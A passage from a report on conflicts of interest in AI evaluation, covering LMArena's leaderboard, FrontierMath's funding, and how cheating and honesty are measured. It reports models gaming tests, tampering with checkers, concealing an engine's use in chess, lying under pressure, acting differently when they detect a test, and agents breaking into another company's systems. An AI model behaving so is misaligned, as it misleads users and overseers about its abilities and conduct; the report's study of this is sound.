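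The size of this effect in points depends on the number of votes. LMArena calculated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, which implies a standard error of about 5 points. Singh and colleagues tested models whose scores had margins of roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if those were 95% margins.

| Variants tested | Average excess, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 5 points | Excess if it is 11 points |
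|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

Singh and colleagues tested this on LMArena's live site by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a developer who is allowed to publish only the higher score benefits from the noise.

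The researchers also ran a simulation that suggested much larger gains. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 in their main text. LMArena replied that these figures depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, distinguishes choosing a variant that scored well by luck from choosing one that voters really prefer, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

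The distinction between real differences and luck is sound. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, and some of that gap was probably real. A developer that publishes the better version isn't misleading anyone about how voters rate it, but it has an unfair advantage over a rival that entered only one version and had to guess which would do best. Luck distorts the rankings less, though it can still move a model several places where scores are close.

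New votes gradually shrink the part of a model's score that is due to luck, but the developer gets its launch-day headlines before that happens. If a model joins the leaderboard with 3,000 votes and an excess of ten points, another 3,000 votes cut the excess to five points, and cutting it to one takes 27,000 new votes in total.

### Unequal access to the data

Battles also supply developers with data. A developer that runs its own model for the site receives every request sent to that model, while one whose model is on a third party's servers could ask for only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

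LMArena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles and that the researchers had missed models such as Llama. But the paper's own figures, 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, add up to 38.6%, so the two sides disagreed more about which models to call open than about their share of battles. LMArena also said it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. This is a reasonable policy for a popular website, but it gives the leading developers more data. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of battles, while no model from Reka, a small developer, exceeded 3.3%.

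The data are useful partly because visitors repeat requests, and 7.3% of those made in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training material. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, and had GPT-4o choose between each copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

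| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly, and the researchers concluded that the gains were specific to Arena-style requests. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human voters. The researchers had already noted that ArenaHard rankings closely matched the site's own, but that match among ordinary models may not hold for models trained on Arena data. A multiple-choice exam also can't show whether the copies had become better at conversation in general. The experiment is good evidence that the data give an advantage on this kind of test. It doesn't show that OpenAI or Google trained on the data, or how many places they would have gained by doing so.

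The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Retirement was more common for open models (88–89%) than for proprietary ones (80%). A retired model's old results can mislead if visitors' requests change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

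### Llama 4

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 distorted the leaderboard because the public got a different version of the Maverick model from the one tested. Meta promoted Maverick's score of 1,417, which put it second, according to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release*. Meta's fine print, quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, disclosed that the site had tested an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality".

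In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the released model to the site. That model ranked well behind the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*. The votes for the experimental version were real, but anyone who chose Maverick because of that version's ranking got a different model. The computer consortia had dealt with the same problem decades earlier by requiring companies to sell the system they tested.

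Arena (formerly LMArena) has since adopted a similar rule. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, allows a model onto the leaderboard only if the public can use it or will be able to within two weeks. If the model is not yet public, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model.

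The policy still permits selective publication. A developer may test several variants, receive the results privately, and withdraw a variant before the test ends. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every result and to set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time, but the policy contains neither rule. Instead, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have arrived after release. Readers can see from this label that the score may partly reflect luck, but not whether the developer tried two variants or 27. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, and it still shares conversations with developers whose unreleased models it tests.

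### A ranking with paying clients

The project became a company in April 2025. It had no settled business model, but expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations. In September LMArena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how visitors rate their models. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the service's annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The investors included the venture arm of Salesforce, which sells AI agents.

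*LMArena Raises $150 Million*, a press release from January 2026, lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies LMArena works with. All three have models on its leaderboard. When LMArena launched its paid service, it promised to judge every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", and nobody has shown that a payment changed a ranking. Anonymous voting also gives clients some protection against each other's influence.

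Arena's conflict of interest is more likely to affect its rules than the votes. Customers pay by usage. If that includes tests of unreleased models, limiting private variants would also limit Arena's sales, and requiring every result to be public could drive clients away. Arena's commercial interest is publicly known, but its revenue figures don't show how much each ranked developer pays. Readers can't check the results against another crowd-based ranking because the only similar startup, Yupp, closed in March 2026.

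In October 2026, Arena also added an alignment leaderboard, which scores models on whether they take actions nobody requested, misattribute statements or facts, or falsely claim to have finished a task. IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. As with Gray Swan's table, this is not evidence of favoritism, but Arena now presents itself as a neutral judge of AI behavior while depending on revenue from the developers it judges.

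### FrontierMath's hidden sponsor

Good test questions are expensive. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that private producers will spend too little on them, because they pay the full cost of a better benchmark but capture only part of its value to society. In their model, a producer that captures a fraction α of that value stops investing when α times the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. Society would be better off if the producer continued until the full marginal benefit equalled the marginal cost. The shortfall becomes harder to fill as models improve, since fewer experts can write questions that still challenge them. Developers have the money to pay for such questions and a use for them.

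Epoch AI, a research group, took this route with FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished and very difficult mathematics problems that it announced in November 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December with a score of just over 25%, while earlier models had scored below 2%. Epoch AI publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support only after o3 was announced. In January a contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

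Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned holdout of 50. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. The contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, admitted in a reply to the post that it had told only some of them and had not named the company. He apologised and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

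This was an undisclosed interest, and some contributors might have refused to write problems that a developer could use to improve its models. OpenAI also had an unfair advantage, because it could run the benchmark as often as it liked while its rivals could not see the problems. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. But commenters pointed out that even without training on the questions, a developer can use a test to decide which of its experimental models to pursue.

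The disclosures don't settle whether any of this inflated o3's score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported the result accurately. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as adding that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the result until it had tested o3 on the holdout, which Epoch AI was still developing. Besiroglu's reply had given the impression that the holdout already existed.

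Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. It also planned to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions for the 50 holdout problems. With a holdout that small, a modest advantage on the other 250 problems could easily go unnoticed, because a model that solves 25% of such problems in the long run would solve anywhere from 7 to 18 of the 50 in about 95% of tests. Dave and colleagues also caution that secrecy is not a complete remedy. In their simulated market, making benchmarks private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few.

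### When a developer buys the evaluator

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for security flaws and for agents that break their operators' policies. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, confirmed the agreement in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, though it was still subject to closing conditions. They had started the company in 2024, and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used its tools. Neither side gave a price, but investors had reportedly valued Promptfoo at $86 million in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*.

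OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents. Customers could benefit, since more of them will probably test their agents if the platform includes the tools. But a company that uses Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's model and a rival's would rely on a test owned by one of the competitors. The owner can decide which failures the software looks for first and which models its engineers support best.

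Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the software open source and to continue supporting many developers' models. Open code is a useful safeguard because rivals can read the tests and point out any that favor OpenAI. Both companies disclosed the deal, and the announcements contain no evidence of a distorted result or an unfair advantage. The possibility of such a sale may still affect evaluators that remain independent. Startups' investors usually hope for a sale or a stock market listing, and a founder who sees developers as likely buyers has a reason not to embarrass them, even if none is a client yet.

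## Why are honesty and safety harder to score credibly than speed?

Honesty is harder to score than speed, even for an evaluator with no clients or investors. To measure speed, SPEC's testers time a program and check its output. Vendors fought for years over which programs to time and which compiler settings to allow, but nobody disputed the definition of a second. Someone testing honesty must first decide what counts as a lie, then choose situations in which a model might lie, recognise the lies, and judge how much they matter.

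### Lies and mistakes

A person who says something false may simply be wrong. Liars say what they believe to be false, so a tester needs some way to find out what a model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues do this in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) by asking about the same fact with and without pressure:

1. The tester gives the model a reason to lie, for instance by making it the press officer of a company with something to hide, and records its answer.
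2. The tester asks about the same fact in several neutral ways. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
3. A second model compares the answer under pressure with the belief. A contradiction is a lie, but a refusal or an evasive reply is not.
4. The tester also compares the belief with the truth, which gives a separate score for accuracy.

In an invented example, the company has recalled a faulty heater, and a journalist asks the model about it.

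| Belief, from neutral questions | Answer to the journalist | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There was a recall | There was no recall | Lie |
| There was no recall | There was no recall | Honest mistake |
| There was no recall | There was a recall | Lie that happens to be true |

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A test that only counted false statements would have scored those models higher because they knew more, and their developers could have advertised the higher scores as progress on honesty.

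The method still has to infer what a model believes from what it says. A model that gave the same false answer to the journalist and to the neutral questions would be judged mistaken rather than dishonest, even if it "knew" better. One could also object that a model playing a press officer is acting a part, although a journalist would be just as misled.

Cheating is also hard to define. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment that tested OpenAI's Astra on "your ability to play chess" against a strong program. A chess engine was available on the same system. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking. In five new runs, Astra never used the engine and lost every game.

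The difference is far too large to be luck. Astra may have honestly read "your ability" as including its tools, in which case the original test mostly measured the effect of unclear wording. The definition may also have alerted Astra that somebody was checking for cheating. Either way, a user who read only the final output would have badly misjudged how well Astra plays chess.

### How much the situation matters

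Small changes to a test can change cheating rates several-fold. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that contained tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that checked the work. Simple measures to close the loopholes cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7%), from about 6.5% to 0.8%. An evaluator can therefore make models look much more honest by closing loopholes in the test, without changing the models.

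Cheating rates also depend on how hard the tasks are. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, a low cheating rate is partly a measure of skill, because a model that gets better at the tasks will cheat less on them even if it is just as willing to cheat when stuck. Customers who give it harder work than the evaluator did will then see more cheating than they expected.

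Evaluators who test agents one at a time may also underestimate how often those agents cheat in teams. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Cheating rates may not be comparable even when they come from the same benchmark. Kouremetis notes that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of records from the hacking benchmark Cybench, while another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. His own figure is 37.1% of successful runs. If 1,000 runs include 100 successes, ten of them through cheating, the cheating rate is 1% of all runs or 10% of successful ones. This choice of denominator could explain part of the gap between NIST's figure and the other two. But those two use the same denominator, so the tenfold difference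 between them must have other causes, such as different models, tools or auditing methods.

A score also applies only to the version tested. The Gray Swan tracker lists reports on Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, dated six days apart, with cheating rates of 18.6% and 8.0% respectively. A company that chose "Gemini 4" because of the lower rate could easily end up with Hydrogen.

### Grading the records

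SPEC's programs have known correct outputs, but a behavioral grader usually has to read a record of what an agent did and decide whether it amounts to cheating. Human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another model as the grader.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested ways to detect cheating on programming problems. Agents could cheat by hardcoding the expected answers or editing the test files. The study compared a model grader, hidden tests and a search for edited files with one another and with human review. The model grader was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection very little. This is encouraging, but a lenient evaluator would mostly exploit the unclear cases.

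Mistakes by the grader distort low cheating rates the most. Take a grader that catches 80% of cheating but wrongly flags 2% of honest runs:

| True cheating rate | Cheating the grader catches | Honest runs it flags | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 60% | 48.0% | 0.8% | 48.8% |

The grader nearly triples the more honest model's cheating rate, and most of the cheating it reports for that model never happened. Having people confirm every flagged run, as NIST did, removes false alarms but does not find the cheating that the grader missed. UK AISI revised its grading model several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating the model missed by checking its results against cases people had found by hand.

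Model graders can have biases as well as random errors. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models could recognize their own writing and tended to rate it more highly. An evaluator that uses one developer's model to grade all the others might therefore favor that developer without taking any money from it. A tested model's explanations can also influence the grader. Thaman found that 72% of cheating episodes included explicit reasoning for the cheat, and suggests that models often present such shortcuts as legitimate problem-solving. This reasoning helps a grader find the cheat, but it could also lead the grader to excuse it.

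### Frequency and severity

A model that skips a test in 5% of runs may be safer than one that destroys somebody's data in 1%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the UK institute's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same. More capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage.

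Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A model rated 40.7% of the incidents negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe. Nobody verified the reports, and users probably post about dramatic failures more readily than dull ones, so the true share of severe incidents could be much lower.

Any overall score has to weigh these categories against each other. If a significant incident counts as three minor ones, a severe incident as ten, and a negligible one as nothing, severe incidents account for 28% of the total harm. If a significant incident counts as ten minor ones and a severe incident as 100, they account for 62%. An evaluator can defend either set of weights, and a simple cheating rate avoids the choice only by giving every incident the same weight.

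### Models that notice the test

Samsung's phone detected benchmark apps by name, but a language model may detect a test from details in the scenario, such as an oddly convenient opportunity to cheat or a company that seems to have been invented for the test.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The models in that study are now well over a year old, and newer ones are probably better at it.

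There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also found causal evidence that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

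Evaluation awareness can change how models rank as well as lower every score. Suppose two models both cheat in 30% of real work but never when they recognise a test. If one recognises half of the tests and the other 90%, their measured cheating rates are 15% and 3%. The second model appears to cheat one-fifth as often because it is better at spotting tests, which is another way capability can be mistaken for safety. A grader can exclude runs in which the model mentions being tested, but not those in which it notices and says nothing.

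### Gray Swan's ranking

Gray Swan's cheating test has most of these problems. The company's researchers write its benchmarks, run them on new models and publish the results. Faisal reports that the test's 25 scenarios take place in 11 environments, and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The last column of the table below converts each cheating rate into a number of scenarios. A model that always cheated in that many scenarios, and never in the others, would get the same rate.

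| Model | Cheating rate | Equivalent number of scenarios out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15.7 |

A model that cheats every time in just one scenario scores 4%, almost exactly Claude Fable 5.2's rate. If nearly all of Fable's cheating came from one scenario and Gray Swan had left that scenario out, Fable's rate would be about 0.1%. It would then rank ahead of Astra, unless Astra's few cheats came from the same scenario. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers can see roughly where a model's cheating occurred.

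A buyer can rely on the large gaps far more than on the order of the top seven models. To bring Gemini 3.8 Flash down from 62.8% to Neon's 8.0%, Gray Swan would have had to drop at least 15 of the 25 scenarios, even if Flash had cheated every time in each of them. No reasonable change to the list would make Flash look as honest as Astra, which scored 0.8%, on this kind of test.

Gray Swan's margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. That range doesn't measure how well the scenarios represent readers' own work, because researchers wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from customers' tasks.

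The company's other tests produce different rankings. InternetUA reports that two Gemini 4 models did best against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. They had 2.3% and 2.5% chances of being broken over 15 attacks, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Outsiders contribute attacks to these tests through public competitions. Gray Swan (2025) described one it ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. The models stayed anonymous during the contest, so participants could not easily favor or target a particular developer.

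Gray Swan publishes an independence policy and a list of changes for the tracker, provides a way to report errors, and lets anyone reuse the data. Faisal adds that Gray Swan has a written policy on conflicts of interest. The company sells tests to developers and is working with Nvidia, whose models it ranks, on 12 new benchmarks. Nemotron's poor results suggest that this partnership did not make Gray Swan lenient toward Nvidia. A 2 December entry in the list of changes mentions a "Meta credit" on the cheating test, but the tracker's front page does not explain what Meta contributed.

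Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs the safety and security committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). OpenAI mentioned his role at Gray Swan when it announced his appointment to its board. OpenAI's models have the four lowest cheating rates on the tracker. Kolter's position is not evidence that Gray Swan favored them, and his expertise is a good reason for both organisations to want him. But the connection matters more than many fees would, and readers wouldn't learn of it from a disclosure that Gray Swan funded the test itself.

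### The holdout dilemma

Gray Swan keeps its test items secret, which protects them from gaming but also prevents readers from checking whether the scenarios are fair and whether a new set is as hard as the old one. Any evaluator that discloses more of its test so that readers can check it gives up some of that protection.

Keeping test scenarios secret may not hide them from developers. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the scenarios there and rely on the developer's promise not to keep or study them. In the worst case, the public can't see the test, but the developer, which has the most to gain from seeing it, has a copy.

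Publishing the test items lets others check a score, but someone still has to do the checking. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These differences could come from settings as much as from bias. Even so, they suggest that a single unrepeated score, which is nearly always what readers get, deserves less trust than its decimal places imply.

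Dave and colleagues at Stanford and the University of British Columbia simulated what happens when evaluators hide their tests. Their simulated market has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each developer's model has six abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. Over 40 rounds, developers decide how to spend their budgets, the evaluator publishes scores on up to 13 benchmarks, and customers choose models. The researchers ran the market ten times with language models making the strategic decisions and 50 times with fixed rules making them.

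The study measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and how well the model met the needs of the customers for whom that benchmark was most relevant. When all the benchmarks went from public to private, the gap shrank on ten of the 13 benchmarks in the runs with language models, and on nine in the runs with fixed rules. It widened on tests of clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions in all ten language-model runs.

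This happens because the simulation represents secrecy by giving the six abilities slightly different weights in a private benchmark than in the public version. Say a model scores 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning. Its score on a public clinical test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35% is 0.605 (0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8). On a private version that weights them equally, its score is 0.65, but the model is no more useful to a doctor. When the researchers kept the weights the same and changed only the reporting, the consistent pattern disappeared.

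Dave and colleagues rightly present these results as hypotheses. They chose the weights themselves, and four of the 13 results reverse when only the customers most concerned about safety are counted. Clinical and legal reasoning never got worse under fixed rules when the market began with a benchmark of specialist knowledge. The simulation also doesn't separately model developers memorizing test items, although preventing memorization is the main reason to hide them. The holdout experiment gives the evaluator no conflict of interest, so it can't show how often secrecy would conceal favoritism.

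The choice of hidden tasks can skew a test of honesty. If the hidden programming tasks are easier than the public description suggests, skilled models can solve more of them without cheating and will seem more honest. An outsider who can't see the tasks is unlikely to notice.

### What would a benchmark special for honesty look like?

A developer could tune an agent to an honesty test by training it never to delete files from a shared build cache like the one in Gray Swan's scenario, while leaving it just as willing to delete another team's database. The developer could also train a model to be evasive when a prompt resembles one of MASK's. The model would lie less on the test, since evasion does not count as lying, but customers might just get fewer useful answers. Training a model not to explain its shortcuts could be worse still, because the model would keep cheating and graders would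 have less evidence to detect it.

The TPC can enforce Clause 0.2 by checking manuals and price lists, but a model's training leaves no separate feature to look up. The developer may not have intended to build a benchmark special either. It may have trained the model to avoid every failure that testers reported last year and sincerely believed this made the model more honest.

Looking for the effect therefore makes more sense than looking for the intent. An evaluator can write new scenarios that keep the temptation but change all the surface details, for instance by replacing the build cache with a shared budget that another department still needs. If a model cheats in 2% of the original runs and 3% of the new ones, its training has probably generalised. If it cheats in 15% of the new ones, the original score is badly misleading, whatever the developer intended. The new scenarios have to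 be about as hard as the old ones, because Thaman's results show that difficulty alone can increase cheating.

This check works only until a developer has seen the new scenarios. After that, the developer can train on them too, so an evaluator would need another set for each major release.

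## Who evaluates frontier models today, who pays them, and what may they publish?

Writing new scenarios for every release takes people and money. For frontier models, the most capable ones available, developers still do most of this work themselves. The 2026 mapping study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 that were not, or roughly two per system card.

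The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' model cards, and some take money from a developer whose models they help evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The researchers found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce, even given how few evaluators and possible donors there are.

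Epoch AI lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, in addition to $3.3 million earlier that year. Coefficient Giving doesn't build the models, so this isn't issuer-pays. But a donor that funds much of a field has a lot of influence over which questions evaluators study, and a conflict of interest can arise if the donor's own money is invested in a developer.

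The study could map only what evaluators and funders disclose, and only evaluations that developers chose to cite. If a developer commissioned three outside tests and cited one, the other two are missing. A count of system cards also misses rankings that evaluators publish on their own websites, as Gray Swan does. The 68% figure also gives every evaluation equal weight, whether it was a month-long investigation or a quick run of a public benchmark.

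### The main evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. But developers give it large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they sell model use. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

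Apollo Research, which studies deception and scheming by AI models, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. It generally asks clients to pay market rates, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluations. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

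Apollo's rules guard against bribes and personal shareholdings, but they can't remove the incentive to seek repeat business. METR avoids that problem by refusing fees, though it still needs developers to give it access.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the outside evaluation of GPT-5 included a test of virology skills from SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks. The security company Irregular also assessed GPT-5. Accenture, a consulting company, joined the field in September 2026 through Faculty, its specialist AI business. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, are publicly funded, so a developer can't threaten their income, but they usually need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

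| Evaluator | Legal form | Who pays | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donors and governments, with free tokens from developers | Anthropic can redact its reports but not veto them |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Generally the party that wants the evaluation | OpenAI reviewed its report on the o1 model first |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, but some decline | OpenAI approves reports on its models |
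| Irregular | Company | The same offer from OpenAI | OpenAI reviewed its report on GPT-5 first |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture | Anthropic, for its work there | No settled standard |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Taxpayers | Publishes its own studies |

### OpenAI's right of approval

OpenAI pays assessors in cash or in credits for using its models, and no payment depends on the results. It reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. According to contract excerpts OpenAI released in November 2025, an assessor may use its findings for research or education only if the use is not commercial, reveals nothing confidential, and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's findings from testing them, and the terms of the contract.

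Suppose an evaluator finds that an early version of a model cheats in 12% of runs. OpenAI trains it further and releases a version that cheats in 3%. The early version never becomes public, so the evaluator still needs permission to report the 12%. OpenAI could reasonably object that 12% doesn't describe the product customers get. But readers would learn a lot from seeing both figures, particularly if the extra training used scenarios like the evaluator's.

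The DeWitt clause gave database vendors similar power over benchmark results, but anyone could buy a database and test it. Testing an unreleased model requires its developer's help. The published terms contain no evidence that OpenAI has blocked an unfavorable report. OpenAI points to assessments by METR, Apollo and Irregular that appeared after its review, but a list of published reports can't show whether others went unpublished. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

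METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. All four companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. None had the right to approve the public report, though METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

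Each company could also redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its information. By then METR had prepared a private report for each company, so one that disliked its report could have withdrawn without readers knowing it had taken part. SPEC's blind first submissions give computer makers much the same option.

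### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model by sending it requests over the internet, so they learn little about how the developer trained it or how the developer's staff use it. In an embedded assessment, evaluators have roughly the same access as an employee to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

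For behavioral evaluation, embedding evaluators at a developer could help with problems that are very hard to detect from outside. Evaluators could look for copies of test scenarios if they can inspect the training data, and check whether the developer published only its best results if they can read the internal ones. But months of working beside a developer's staff could also make an evaluator unintentionally more lenient.

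The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks examining some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators, although on site, could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

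In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

### Accenture's contract

On 18 September Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate and attack its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year. METR's entire $71 million would cover about four months of that. Anthropic may not spend its whole share on Accenture, but a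 commercial evaluator may still have far more money than the best-known nonprofit.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

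A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it probably doesn't need Anthropic's fees. Operational dependence is harder to rule out, because Accenture uses Claude Code heavily. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, and could lose consulting work if its report frightened them away from Claude. In the leniency model, all of this adds to V, the value of the future business at risk.

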